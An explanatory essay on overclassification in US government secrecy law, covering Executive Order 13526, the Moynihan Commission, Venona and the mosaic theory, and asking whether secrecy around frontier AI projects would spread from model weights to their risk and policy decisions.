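# Overclassification, and Whether Secrecy About Frontier AI Would Spread

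## How the United States makes information secret, and what counts as too much

Overclassification means marking government information as secret when national security does not require it, or marking it at a higher level or for longer than necessary. People have complained about it for about as long as the United States has had a classification system. President Franklin Roosevelt issued the first executive order on classification in 1940, and his successors have largely run the system through their own orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. In 2010 Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which the Congressional Research Service covers in *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

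The question of how much to keep secret now applies to frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of the day. A foreign state would gain from stealing such a model, so there is a case for secrecy about at least part of any project that builds one. But the public has an interest in knowing how dangerous the model is and what the people in charge decide to do about it. The question is already a practical one, because in June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

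### Classification under Executive Order 13526

The general rules now in force come from Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information only if four conditions are met. The official must have original classification authority, which is the power to make information secret in the first place. The information must be owned by the US government, under its control, or produced by or for it. It must concern one of eight subjects, among them military plans, intelligence sources, foreign relations, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and projects, and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". Finally, the official must judge that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage the national defence or foreign relations of the United States, and be able to identify or describe that damage.

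The official must be able to describe the damage but does not have to write the description down when making the decision. A written description is required only if someone later challenges the decision or demands access. These rules appear in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Classified National Security Information* (2010). They are binding and were issued under the order by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees classification.

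The level of classification depends on the harm expected from disclosure: "damage" for Confidential, "serious" damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave" damage for Top Secret. Obama's order gives no scale for telling these apart. Officials in significant doubt about whether to classify information must not classify it, though nobody can go to court to enforce this rule. Officials in doubt between levels must choose the lower one. The order also forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition.

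Original classification authority belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they delegate it to in writing. There were 1,491 such officials in 2021, according to Senate testimony by Elizabeth Goitein (2023), *Modernizing the Government's Classification System*. Goitein works at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, and campaigns for less secrecy.

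Most secret documents are created through derivative classification, in which someone restates classified information in a new document. That person must carry over the old markings and needs no original classification authority. According to Goitein's figures, there were nearly 50 million derivative decisions in the 2017 fiscal year and just over 50,000 original ones. In principle, the person marking the document exercises no judgement, but the markings still tend to become more restrictive. Under ISOO's rules, the whole document takes the highest level of any paragraph in it and the longest duration of any of its sources. The markings do not include the reason for the original decision, so they do not show a later reader why the information is secret.

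The same rules include countermeasures. Authors must mark each paragraph separately, using "(U)" for unclassified ones. The order also requires them to put classified material in an addendum wherever practicable, so that the rest can circulate freely.

Many derivative decisions rest on a classification guide, a document listing which facts about a programme are classified, at what level and for how long. An official with original authority approves the guide, which then governs everything written in the programme. ISOO requires guides to state precisely which elements must be protected, but they need to list what is unclassified only "when useful". A guide that lists a model's "capabilities" as secret would classify more of a project's paperwork than one that lists only its architecture.

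Obama's order also lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if together they reveal a further connection that itself meets the standard for classification. For example, ten test results that are harmless on their own might together show what an AI system can do.

Every original classification decision must set a date or event that ends the secrecy. If the official cannot settle on an earlier date, the default is ten years, and the ordinary maximum is 25. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, "whether or not the records have been reviewed". Agency heads may exempt specific information in nine categories, including intelligence sources, cryptologic systems, war plans still in effect and current vulnerabilities of infrastructure. After 50 years, only human sources and key design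 concepts of weapons of mass destruction remain exempt, except in extraordinary cases. Goitein testified that in practice agencies review the records before declassifying them, and a backlog builds up.

A classification marking also determines who may read the information. A reader needs a clearance (a finding of eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" the particular information for official work. A few senior officials can create a special access programme for exceptionally vulnerable information, which excludes most people who hold the right clearance.

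### Restricted Data, controlled information and not publishing

A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers nuclear secrets. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 10.725.3 Definitions* defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Another federal regulation, *Restricted data* (1979), describes such data as classified "when originated or by operation of the law", which is why it is often called "born secret".

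The phrase is a little too strong for current practice. Under the Energy Department's rules, *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (the abbreviations stand for Restricted Data and two categories derived from it), the director of the department's Office of Classification decides whether new information is Restricted Data. The director must weigh the help it would give an adversary against, among other things, the benefit of publication to public discussion. The four conditions of Obama's order require no such weighing, since they cover only damage. Unlike the order, the nuclear rules also presume that information solely about public health and safety is unclassified. That difference could matter a good deal to anyone hoping to read an AI project's safety findings.

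The two regimes also differ on private information. The energy secretary or deputy secretary can classify, as Restricted Data, information that a private party generated without any government contract. The order gives no official an equivalent power. If a company trains a model with its own money and keeps it on its own machines, officials therefore cannot classify the model under the order unless the government comes to own or control it. They could still classify the government's own report about the model.

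Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is unclassified information whose handling or distribution the government restricts. Before Obama created the CUI programme in 2010, agencies used more than 100 different markings for such material, according to the Federal Register's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016). The programme's rules, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), require each control to rest on a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy, and an agency's general discretion is not enough. CUI is separate from the three levels of classification and requires no finding of damage to national security. It may be shared when doing so serves a lawful government purpose.

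Finally, an agency may not publish a document. The document has no marking and no one has decided to keep it secret, but outsiders see it only if the agency releases it or someone obtains it, for instance through a Freedom of Information Act request. To them, the effect can look much like classification. Secrecy about AI could therefore grow considerably without any new classification decisions, and counts of those decisions would not reflect it.

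### Three meanings of overclassification

Goitein uses "overclassification" to mean classifying information that needs no protection, classifying it at too high a level, or keeping it classified after it is no longer sensitive. Other critics also object to classifying information that meets the legal standard but would do more good than harm if released. It helps to separate this objection from two other charges, that the information fails the legal standard altogether and that officials have marked it too high or for too long.

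An invented document shows how they can differ. Suppose that a government laboratory tests one of its own AI models in 2026 and writes a three-paragraph memorandum, with every paragraph marked Top Secret until 2051. The first paragraph describes an unrepaired flaw that the model found in the software that runs a common type of electrical substation. The second acknowledges that the tests cost twice their budget because a manager ordered the wrong equipment. The third records that the model crossed the laboratory's own danger threshold and that the director decided to continue training it.

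The budget paragraph fails the legal standard. Nobody can describe any damage to national security from its release, and the order forbids classification to conceal inefficiency or error. The director's decision is harder to judge. It would show a rival roughly how capable the model is, and an official could describe that as damage, so it may well qualify as Confidential or higher. Someone could accept this and still think the public's interest in knowing outweighs the damage. In "some exceptional cases," Obama's order lets a senior official declassify information that still meets the standard because the public interest is greater. But the order leaves this to the official's discretion and creates no right that a court could enforce. So someone can call the director's decision overclassified without accusing anybody of breaking the rules.

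The substation flaw plainly deserves secrecy, but if disclosure would cause serious rather than exceptionally grave damage, it should have been classified Secret. Once the operators have repaired every substation, there is nothing left to protect, so the classification should have been set to end then rather than in 2051.

An auditor who checked only whether each paragraph met the standard for classification might fault one in three, but a critic using all three meanings of overclassification could fault every paragraph. Correcting the budget paragraph's marking to "(U)" would not make the paragraph public, because it would still be part of a Top Secret memorandum until someone extracted it.

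### From secret weights to other secrets

Scope expansion is the spread of secrecy beyond the information that justified it. It has four dimensions. Secrecy can extend to other subjects, as from the substation flaw to the budget. It can also rise in level, last longer, or restrict access to fewer people, as when officials move a document into a special access programme and cleared colleagues can no longer see it.

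Scope expansion is sometimes justified. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how spies might analyse an AI facility's power use to learn about the design of its models, so a project might have good reason to protect even ordinary electricity records. Scope expansion becomes overclassification only when the newly secret information fails one of the three tests above.

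Secrecy in an AI project would most likely start with the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it and outside its developers' control. The file may run to terabytes, but an article in AI Frontiers notes that copying it is trivial for someone with unrestricted access. The same article describes five security levels that researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, have proposed for AI models. The highest is meant to withstand the most capable state espionage organisations, which may have more than 1,000 staff and can combine hacking with recruited insiders and tampered hardware. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told AI Frontiers that most work in the laboratories would not need direct read access to the full weights, so the strictest measures could be confined to small groups.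 Even if the weights are secure, a rival may train a smaller model to imitate a deployed model's answers.

If the weights must be secret, the most important question is whether secrecy would spread to the project's risk and policy decisions, including its findings about danger, its safety thresholds, and its choices about training, release and use. Derivative classification from the weights alone would probably not reach these, because a risk assessment does not restate the numbers in the file. An official would have to take a further step, such as writing a guide that lists capabilities or test results as classified elements, making a new original classification decision about the assessment itself, or classifying a set of individually harmless findings because together they are revealing. An agency might also apply a CUI marking, or publish nothing. The disagreement is largely over whether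 officials would take these steps and whether they should.

Some argue that officials have such strong incentives for secrecy that it would spread from the weights to risk and policy decisions whatever the rules. Goitein's testimony belongs to this tradition, as does the congressional commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, which found in 1997 that the system served too often "to deny the public an understanding of the policymaking process". Defenders of broad secrecy reply that much of the spread would be justified, because a rival could use findings about danger and decisions about training to learn what a model can do and where to look. Others hold that a project can and should keep its weights secret while publishing its risk and policy decisions.

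## The case that secrecy grows by its own incentives

In March 1997, the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy made the best-known official case that secrecy spreads regardless of the rules. Congress had created the commission, usually called the Moynihan Commission after its chairman, three years earlier to study how the executive branch makes and keeps secrets. Congress had ordered such an inquiry only once before, from a commission led by the lawyer Loyd Wright that reported in 1957.

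The Moynihan Commission's *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997) lists twelve members. Moynihan was a Democrat, and the vice chairman, Representative Larry Combest of Texas, was a Republican. The others included Senator Jesse Helms, a very conservative Republican, the Democratic congressman Lee Hamilton, the political scientist Samuel Huntington, and John Deutch, who had just run the CIA. Moynihan described the report as unanimous in *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (1997). Because Helms and Deutch signed it, the findings are hard to attribute to a dislike of the intelligence agencies.

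The commission found that officials classified more than national security required and still protected the most important secrets badly. It thought these failings were connected, because people who see trivial papers stamped Secret lose respect for the stamp, and money spent guarding those papers is not available to protect important secrets. Government Executive's *Panel* (1997) opened its account of the report with the conclusion that the best way to protect national security secrets is to classify less.

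*Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's report, describes an intelligence agency that classified a memorandum about a "family day" for employees' relatives because the person who signed it worked under cover. The memorandum would have been unclassified without the name. When the commission's staff asked why certain briefing slides were classified, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

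The Moynihan Commission objected to keeping information secret without a good reason, or after the reason had gone. But in its overview chapter, it defended secrecy for military surprise, key technologies, diplomatic negotiations and the identities of informants, as well as some secrecy for officials' internal deliberations while they are still forming a policy. So the commission would probably have let an AI project debate in private whether to release a model.

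### What the commission recommended

The Moynihan Commission's main recommendation was a statute to govern secrets other than nuclear ones, which already had their own. The commission thought a law would give officials grounds for refusing to classify information and supervisors grounds for questioning decisions to classify. The draft statute in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* would have allowed classification only where there was a "demonstrable need" to protect the information for national security. Officials would have had to weigh that need against the public benefit of disclosure, and to leave the information unclassified if they had significant doubt. Obama's executive order on classification has a similar rule on doubt but does not require officials to weigh the benefit of disclosure.

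Under the draft, secrecy would have ended after ten years unless the agency certified again, based on current risks, that the particular information still needed protection. After 30 years, everything would have become public unless release would demonstrably harm a person or the government's ongoing activities. Agencies would therefore have had to justify keeping old secrets. A National Declassification Center would have coordinated releases across agencies, which together held more than 1.5 billion pages of classified records over 25 years old. The president would have had to publish the procedures for public comment, and nobody could have read the statute as permission to withhold information from Congress.

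The commission also wanted a single independent oversight office that could demand compliance from agencies, detailed written reasons for every original classification decision, and training for the people who mark documents derivatively. It asked for a directive on "sources and methods", a phrase that intelligence agencies were using to classify almost anything they collected, including material from newspapers. Other proposals covered computer security and common standards for clearances and special access programmes. Moynihan and Helms introduced a bill based on the draft in May 1997, but most of what the commission recommended never happened, according to later testimony on Unredacted, a blog about government secrecy.

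### Secrecy as a form of regulation

Moynihan also offered an explanation of why the problem kept returning. In *Chairman's Foreword*, his introduction to the report, he wrote that the report's largest purpose was to introduce the public to the idea that secrecy is a kind of government regulation. Unlike ordinary regulations, which tell citizens how they must behave, secrecy limits what they may know, and "the citizen is not told what may not be known."

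In the 1930s federal agencies were issuing large numbers of rules with the force of law, and people often could not find out what the rules were. Congress responded with the Federal Register Act of 1935, which required agencies to publish their rules, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which let citizens question regulations and challenge them in court. The Freedom of Information Act followed in 1966. Americans still complain of overregulation, but a factory owner who thinks a safety rule is pointless can read it, lobby against it and sue. Nobody can do the same about a secret memorandum unless they know or guess that it exists. Moynihan therefore thought secrecy lacked the main check on other regulation, which is resistance from the people it affects.

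The analogy is limited because the executive orders on classification and the list of subjects that officials may classify are public, so a citizen knows roughly what may be secret. But the orders are so broad that the real rules are in the classification guides, and the commission noted that many of the guides were classified.

To explain why officials would keep adding to these hidden rules, Moynihan turned to the German sociologist Max Weber. In a passage from *Economy and Society* (1922) that appears in Harper's Magazine's *Weber Official Secrets and Bureaucratic Warfare* (2009), Weber argued that a bureaucracy strengthens its position by keeping its knowledge and intentions secret, because people cannot criticise what they cannot see. He accepted that some official business requires secrecy, but argued that officials' interest in power carries secrecy "far beyond" that business. In another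 translation of the passage, in Caslon Analytics' *Secrecy guide*, Weber wrote that officials resist parliament in particular, out of "a sure power instinct".

This came 75 years before the commission reported, and it is close to a definition of scope expansion. An official has a good reason to keep one thing secret but also an interest in keeping many other things secret, and outsiders cannot easily tell which secrets the good reason covers.

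Moynihan added that secrets have an exchange value inside government. An agency can trade a secret for another agency's secret, or for access to people and meetings, but it can't do this with information everyone already has. Moynihan thought this also led officials to undervalue public information, and his example was the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The planners hoped to set off a revolt against Fidel Castro. A year earlier, the social scientist Lloyd Free had surveyed 1,000 Cubans and concluded that they were unlikely to abandon their "overwhelming allegiance" to him. Government agencies received the report, and no revolt took place. Moynihan suspected that the survey would have had more influence if it had been classified, though the planners might have ignored a secret report too.

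### Venona

Moynihan's main example of secrecy misinforming the government was Venona, the US Army's project to decode telegrams sent by Soviet intelligence officers in the 1940s. The codebreakers read their first message in December 1946 and eventually deciphered all or part of about 2,900 telegrams, which revealed extensive Soviet espionage in Washington. From 1948 the army passed the material to the FBI, whose director, J. Edgar Hoover, kept most of it in his vault. The CIA did not learn of the project until 1952. The public heard almost nothing about it until July 1995, when the government began releasing the telegrams, largely at Moynihan's urging, according to History News Network.

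President Harry Truman apparently did not know about Venona either. He repeatedly dismissed charges of espionage against former officials such as Alger Hiss and Harry Dexter White, both of whom appeared under cover names in the telegrams. If Truman was never told, the Soviet government knew more about the programme than he did. William Weisband, an American cipher clerk, had told the Soviets about it in 1948, and from 1949 Kim Philby, a British liaison officer secretly working for them, received summaries of the translations.

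It is not certain that Truman was never told about Venona. The Moynihan Commission's historical appendix says only that "it would appear" he wasn't. It quotes the official history by Robert Louis Benson and Michael Warner, who knew of no definitive evidence that anyone had told him and concluded that he either was never briefed or failed to grasp what Venona meant. But Moynihan's foreword to the same report states flatly that nobody informed Truman, and his 1998 book, *Secrecy*, repeats the claim without qualification, as quoted by the historian Weinstein in *The Cult of Secrecy*.

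Moynihan also argued that publishing the facts would have calmed the country. Senator Joseph McCarthy would have had less room to invent spies, and those who thought the affair was a witch-hunt would have had to accept that some of the spies were real. Weinstein, who had worked in the Soviet intelligence archives, agreed with much of this. He reported that the spy networks had largely collapsed in 1945 after two defections, so the later panic was about a threat that had mostly passed. *D.C. Confidential* (1998), a review in the conservative National Review, argued instead that disclosure would have confirmed the right's worst suspicions and that the left would have ignored the evidence, as it had ignored other evidence about the Soviet Union. The reviewer still found no justification for leaving the president uninformed.

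It is also unclear whether the people who kept Venona secret were serving their own interests. Moynihan's foreword presents officials as gaining power by withholding secrets. But the commission's appendix calls the army and the FBI "appropriately cautious" in keeping Venona from the CIA, because Soviet agents had infiltrated the wartime agency from which the CIA descended. Benson and Warner thought continued secrecy was "not illogical" while the United States was fighting in Korea and might soon be at war with the Soviet Union. Venona is therefore fairly good evidence that secrecy can leave a government badly informed, but much weaker evidence that selfish motives produce secrecy.

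### Why an official reaches for the stamp

A few powerful men decided who learned of Venona, but ordinary officials do most classification while writing ordinary documents. Seven official reviews between 1956 and 1997, including the Moynihan Commission's, found that the government was classifying too much. This happened under several different executive orders, which suggests that the wording of any one order is not the problem. In *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, Goitein and Shapiro (2011) argue that officials depart from sensible-looking rules because many pressures push them towards secrecy and essentially none push them away from it.

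The most mundane pressure is time. Someone has to read a document carefully to decide that it can safely stay unclassified, while classifying it takes a moment. Goitein cited a 2008 study in which former officials from the Office of the Secretary of Defense admitted to classifying nearly everything they wrote ahead of a decision. They were working under tight deadlines and erred on the side of caution. Most of these documents were probably policy papers, the kind at issue in an AI project.

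Fear of punishment also encourages secrecy. An official who releases something sensitive may lose a clearance or a job, or be prosecuted. Goitein testified that no one had ever faced serious consequences for wrongly classifying information, and she quoted a former FBI official who called it "a truism that no one ever got in trouble for over-classifying." The written penalties for overclassification have grown stricter. President Richard Nixon's order provided for a reprimand after repeated abuse, Jimmy Carter's added suspension and dismissal for wilful offenders, and Obama's covers negligence as well. But agencies have no regular means of finding out who overclassifies, so officials have little reason to worry about the penalties.

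Moynihan's complaint that there were "no sanctions for disclosure" is compatible with this, because he was talking about senior people. The commission's appendix says that officials from deputy assistant secretary upwards leaked with impunity, usually to help or hurt some policy. But a civilian navy analyst who gave a magazine publisher classified photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier was sentenced to two years in prison. If both accounts are right, junior staff classify nearly everything to protect themselves, and their superiors choose which parts to leak to the newspapers.

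Secrecy gives some officials benefits other than safety. A retired intelligence official quoted by Goitein had noticed that busy people left unclassified papers at the bottom of their piles, while a higher marking got a document read and made its author look important. Agencies also use classification to keep information from rivals. Former intelligence officers told the *Washington Post* that the CIA had reclassified some of its most sensitive information at a higher level so that staff at the National Counterterrorism Center could not see it. A former CIA officer said that colleagues did the same within a single operation, moving the work into a channel that a troublesome critic could not access.

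Classification can also hide misconduct. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official gave instructions to classify documents on radiation experiments with human subjects if they might turn public opinion against the agency or lead to lawsuits. The George W. Bush administration told the public that the prisoners at Guantánamo Bay were "the worst of the worst" while classifying its assessments of how dangerous each one was. When the assessments leaked, they showed that the government had recorded no reason for transferring many of the prisoners there.

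Later documents then copy the first official's decision. The commission found that derivative marking accounted for 94 per cent of classification actions over the previous six years, and that many of the people doing it did not realise they were classifying anything. The guides they consult can be very loose. A 2005 State Department guide told staff to classify information about some international disputes if its release might "inflame emotions", stir up an old controversy or harm American interests in some other way. Almost any honest account of a dispute could do that, so a person applying such a guide is in effect making an original classification decision without the authority to make one.

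Some officials overclassify because they doubt that sensitive information will be protected if it is left unclassified. The commission counted at least 52 markings for sensitive but unclassified information, and agencies did not trust one another to respect them. Some officials admitted that they had classified such information inappropriately because they knew a classified document would be handled with care. The government has since replaced these markings with the Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) programme, so that motive may now be weaker.

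These pressures explain why there is too much secrecy at any one time, but they don't by themselves explain why it would grow. The commission suggested one way it could. A secrecy system depends on classifying the right things, admitting only trustworthy people and punishing those who break the rules. When officials believe that punishment isn't working, they tend to compensate by classifying more and tightening access. But wider secrecy leads to more leaks and less respect for the system, which gives officials more reason to compensate. Imitation adds to this. Moynihan observed that competing organisations come to resemble one another, and that after 80 years half the buildings in Washington seemed to have an intelligence bureau.

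### A worked example

The argument does not assume that officials are dishonest or power-hungry. In an example with invented numbers, an official at a government AI laboratory has written a memorandum explaining why the laboratory raised the danger threshold for its newest model. The official thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that publishing it would help an adversary. If that happened, superiors would trace the release to the official, whose career would suffer a loss worth $300,000. The expected personal penalty for releasing the memorandum is therefore $300,000 ÷ 500, or $600. Classifying it takes about $5 worth of the official's time, and nobody will ever check whether the marking was justified, so the official classifies it.

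The calculation is different for the public. Helping the adversary would do $10 million of damage, but the chance of that is 1 in 500, so the expected damage from release is $20,000. Publication would let outside researchers check the reasoning and let Congress question it, which is worth $200,000. The benefit exceeds the expected damage, so the memorandum should be public.

Both calculations use the same honest estimate of the risk, and the official has broken no rule. If the memorandum meets the damage test in Obama's order, the official may classify it but doesn't have to, so the official's incentives determine the choice.

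The official will release the memorandum only if the chance of harm is below 1 in 60,000, which is $5 divided by $300,000. The public would want it released at any chance below 1 in 50, which is $200,000 divided by $10 million. When the risk falls between those two figures, the official keeps secret something that ought to be published. Making the memorandum more valuable to the public would not change the official's decision, because the official's calculation does not include the value of openness.

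The same official, with the same $300,000 and $5 at stake, would treat other documents as follows.

| Document | Chance that release does harm | Damage if it does | Value of openness | What the official does | What the public needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold memorandum | 1 in 500 | $10 million | $200,000 | Classifies ($600 against $5) | Publication ($20,000 against $200,000) |
| Model weights | 1 in 2 | $1 billion | $50 million | Classifies ($150,000 against $5) | Secrecy ($500 million against $50 million) |
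| Staff holiday rota | 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $100 | Releases ($0.30 against $5) | Publication ($10 against $100) |
| Obscure note on training methods | 1 in 100,000 | $100 billion | $200,000 | Releases ($3 against $5) | Secrecy ($1 million against $200,000) |

The official makes the right decision about the weights and the holiday rota, so the model does not imply that everything becomes secret. The note on training methods is an awkward case for critics of overclassification, because an official can lose no more than a career, however large the disaster, and may therefore worry too little about a very unlikely catastrophe. The same incentives that produce too much secrecy about moderately sensitive documents could produce too little about a few extremely dangerous ones.

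Suppose a colleague quotes the classified memorandum in a report to the laboratory's board. The rules require the colleague to carry over the marking, and leaving it off is an offence even if no harm follows. If the chance of getting caught is 1 in 20, the expected penalty is $15,000. The first official's decision, made over a $600 risk, is now much harder to reverse, although the information is no more dangerous than before. A believable penalty for overclassifying would change that official's choice. With a 1 in 10 chance of a $7,000 fine, classifying would have an expected cost of $705, and release would become the safer choice. Goitein and Shapiro proposed audits for this reason.

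Real officials do not make calculations like these. Many care about openness, and some will publish even when it harms them. But a person who joins an office where colleagues have got into trouble for releasing things, and never for withholding them, can pick up the same habits without calculating anything. The strength of those habits is uncertain because the evidence consists mostly of insiders' recollections, official reviews and striking cases. Goitein and Shapiro had no measurements of how often officials classify documents for one reason rather than another.

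### What this predicts for an AI project

If this account of incentives is right, secrecy that begins with the weights will spread to documents from which a spy could learn very little. It should spread first to whatever people use most closely with the weights in their daily work. The commission found a similar spread with weapons systems, where officials who had good reason to protect certain systems also classified information about logistics and administrative support, though it was doubtful that disclosing it could have done any damage.

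Secrecy should spread quickly to documents about risk and policy decisions. Busy people often write these documents ahead of a decision, and they are more likely to embarrass someone than a wiring diagram is. A finding that a model is dangerous might alarm Congress or give a rival agency grounds to interfere. Senior officials can release what suits them, so reassuring findings should come out more readily than worrying ones. The public would then hear a fair amount about the project's safety, but the selection would make the project look safer than it was.

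Secrecy will probably also outlast its reasons, because officials get little credit for declassifying. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from 1961 to 1971, had his journal cleared with almost no deletions before he left office. According to Weinstein, Energy Department reviewers examined it again years later and cut many passages, including information that was already public and an account of taking his children trick-or-treating. Reviewers might likewise withhold an AI project's old safety findings long after its weights had become obsolete.

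These predictions apply best to a project that the government runs or whose staff hold clearances. Goitein and Shapiro did not study private companies, which have trade secrets to protect but also customers to reassure and employees who want to publish.

Some of the evidence against the model comes from the commission's own report. By 1995 the number of classification actions had fallen to its lowest level since ISOO began counting in 1979. The number of original classifiers had dropped from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s to fewer than 5,400, and intelligence agencies had cut their special compartments from an estimated 800 in the late 1980s to roughly 300. After Secretary Hazel O'Leary began an "openness initiative" in 1993, the Energy Department declassified far more than it had in the previous five decades combined, according to *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, a review in Issues in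 Science and Technology. The same review notes that the executive branch itself began most of these efforts and that Congress opposed many of them, which is almost the reverse of what Weber would have expected.

A defender of the model can reply that release was less frightening because the Cold War had just ended, and that O'Leary had changed what her staff could expect to be praised for. This is reasonable, but it implies that leaders can change the incentives, so secrecy need not keep growing. And if defenders explain every increase in secrecy by incentives and every decrease by a change in incentives, no evidence could contradict the model.

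The model therefore needs tests that could show it is wrong. One is to look for technical programmes that guarded a valuable secret for years and still published their risk assessments and policy decisions, including the embarrassing ones, without a court or a leak forcing them to. Finding several would count heavily against the prediction that secrecy must spread. Another is to have independent reviewers with clearances read a sample of the documents that secrecy had spread to. If most of them would have helped an adversary, the spread would look more like prudence than self-protection. The most direct test would be to introduce real penalties for overclassifying in some offices and not in others. If officials in both groups kept classifying at the same rate, fear of one-sided punishment could not be the main cause.

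## The case for broad secrecy

Defenders of broad secrecy think that wrongly releasing information usually does more harm than wrongly classifying it. They can therefore accept that officials have selfish reasons to classify and still want the system to lean towards secrecy. If secrecy about frontier AI did spread, they would expect cleared reviewers to find that much of it had been prudent.

Combest, the Moynihan Commission's vice chairman, held a moderate version of this view. In *Vice Chairman's Foreword* (1997), he agreed that the government classified too much information and kept it secret for too long. He accepted Moynihan's description of secrecy as a form of regulation and wanted tighter limits on what officials could classify. But he thought the commission's report might go too far towards a "culture of openness". He wrote that if the system had to lean one way, "it should err on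 the side of secrecy".

Combest's main practical objection was to President Bill Clinton's 1995 order, which required documents more than 25 years old to be declassified automatically by 2000. Combest thought this would pull trained specialists away from intelligence work for the benefit of historians and other special interests. He preferred to release documents that had historic significance or bore on public policy, and to leave the rest for later. He also wrote that citizens don't want the government to withhold what they need to judge national policy. By that standard, records of an AI project's decisions about risk would be among the first released.

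Combest told the Senate that May that the commission's recommendations were sound, but he asked for "baby steps" (*Statement by Vice Chairman Larry Combest*, 1997). He also asked senators to consider whether opponents of reform were exercising good judgement or protecting their turf, a suspicion much like Moynihan's.

### A release cannot be undone

Combest warned that a failure to keep secrets could cause irreparable harm and deaths. Officials can later release a document they wrongly withheld, but they can't take back a release. In RAND's *Media Leaks Hinder Intelligence Gathering* (2007), the former CIA officer James Bruce wrote that once a foreign target learns how American intelligence watches it, it hides better or feeds the watchers false information. Some of the lost access never returns, and agencies can recover the rest, though sometimes only partially and at great expense.

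This argument can justify withholding even a document that is probably harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a document has a 10 per cent chance of doing $10 million of damage, and that public access to it is worth $200,000 a year for ten years. Releasing it today brings $2 million of benefit and $1 million of expected damage, for a net gain of $1 million. If officials will know in a year whether the document is dangerous, waiting costs the first $200,000 of benefit but leaves a 90 per cent chance of safely gaining the other $1.8 million, which is worth $1.62 million. Officials should therefore wait, even though releasing the document today would, on average, do more good than harm.

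The calculation works only if somebody looks at the document again after a year, and the backlog of old records suggests that often nobody will. It also assumes that the public benefit is spread evenly over time. If the document explains why an AI laboratory is about to begin a dangerous training run, most of the benefit comes while Congress can still object. If $1.5 million of the $2 million benefit comes in the first year, waiting is worth only 90 per cent of the remaining $500,000, or $450,000, so immediate release is clearly better.

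A policy error can be irreversible too. Suppose a secret risk assessment contains a mistake that outside researchers would have caught, and the project relies on that assessment to release a model that anyone can copy. Declassifying the assessment later would reveal the mistake but could not undo the release. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason for caution about disclosing a training method, which historians could study just as well in ten years, but a much weaker reason for withholding a decision that people could still change.

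### Harmless facts can combine into a harmful one

Another argument for secrecy, usually called the mosaic theory, is that an adversary can assemble a secret from pieces that reveal nothing individually. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of certain researchers in MKULTRA, its secret programme of research into controlling human behaviour. The court also let the agency withhold the names of their institutions, because someone who knew the field could deduce who had run a project from where it took place.

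Combest feared the same thing on a larger scale. If the government released old documents in bulk, a hostile intelligence service could search them for patterns that the officials releasing them had missed, such as which subjects interested American intelligence most.

This could happen to an AI project. Suppose a county publishes the capacity of a new power line to a data centre, the project advertises for specialists in an unusual way of connecting chips, and its safety board announces the date of its next review. A rival could estimate the size of the training run from the power line's capacity, guess something about the design from the advertisement, and infer from the review date when there will be finished weights to steal, even though the board disclosed nothing technical.

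Jaffer (2010) pointed out in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument for secrecy. That argument has no natural limit. Ten facts can combine in 1,013 ways, and a hundred facts in more than a million trillion trillion. No official can check all of these combinations, and nobody can prove that a given fact is useless to an adversary whose other information is unknown. David Pozen, then a law student, argued in an article covered by WNYC Studios' radio report *Sum of Its Parts* that the theory is by its nature especially prone to abuse.

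Courts have already applied the mosaic theory well beyond spying. In 1982, according to the Department of Justice, a federal court allowed the Navy to withhold the total quantities of prescription drugs it dispensed to the office of Congress's physician. The records named no patients, but the court thought that someone who knew what the drugs were for could learn about individuals' medical care. It relied on reasoning from an earlier case about the CIA. The ruling was under appeal when the department described it. Just Security, a website on law and national security, reports that the government has increasingly used the theory to resist requests for information since the attacks of September 2001.

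One way to limit the mosaic theory is to require officials to name the other pieces and the secret they would reveal together. The CIA could do this in the MKULTRA case, and the AI project could do it for the power line. An official who can say only that a memorandum might mean something to somebody has not given a reason to classify it. A mosaic also usually takes several pieces to complete, so officials may need to withhold only one or two, and they can often choose the ones the public needs least. For example, the project could keep its chip design out of job advertisements and still announce when its safety board meets.

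### The evidence of damage is often secret

Bruce also argued that the public debate is lopsided because anyone can see the drawbacks of secrecy, such as an absurdly classified memorandum, while nearly all the convincing evidence of harm from disclosure is itself classified. He wrote that press leaks had damaged the CIA's sources and methods hundreds of times in ten years, but he could not describe the cases. One of his few public witnesses was Stanislav Lunev, a former Russian military intelligence officer, who recalled being amazed at how often he found very sensitive information in American newspapers. At a conference summarized in the Heritage Foundation's *Containing Sensitive Information in a Free Society*, former Justice Department official Shannen Coffin added that the government often can't rebut a published leak without doing further damage.

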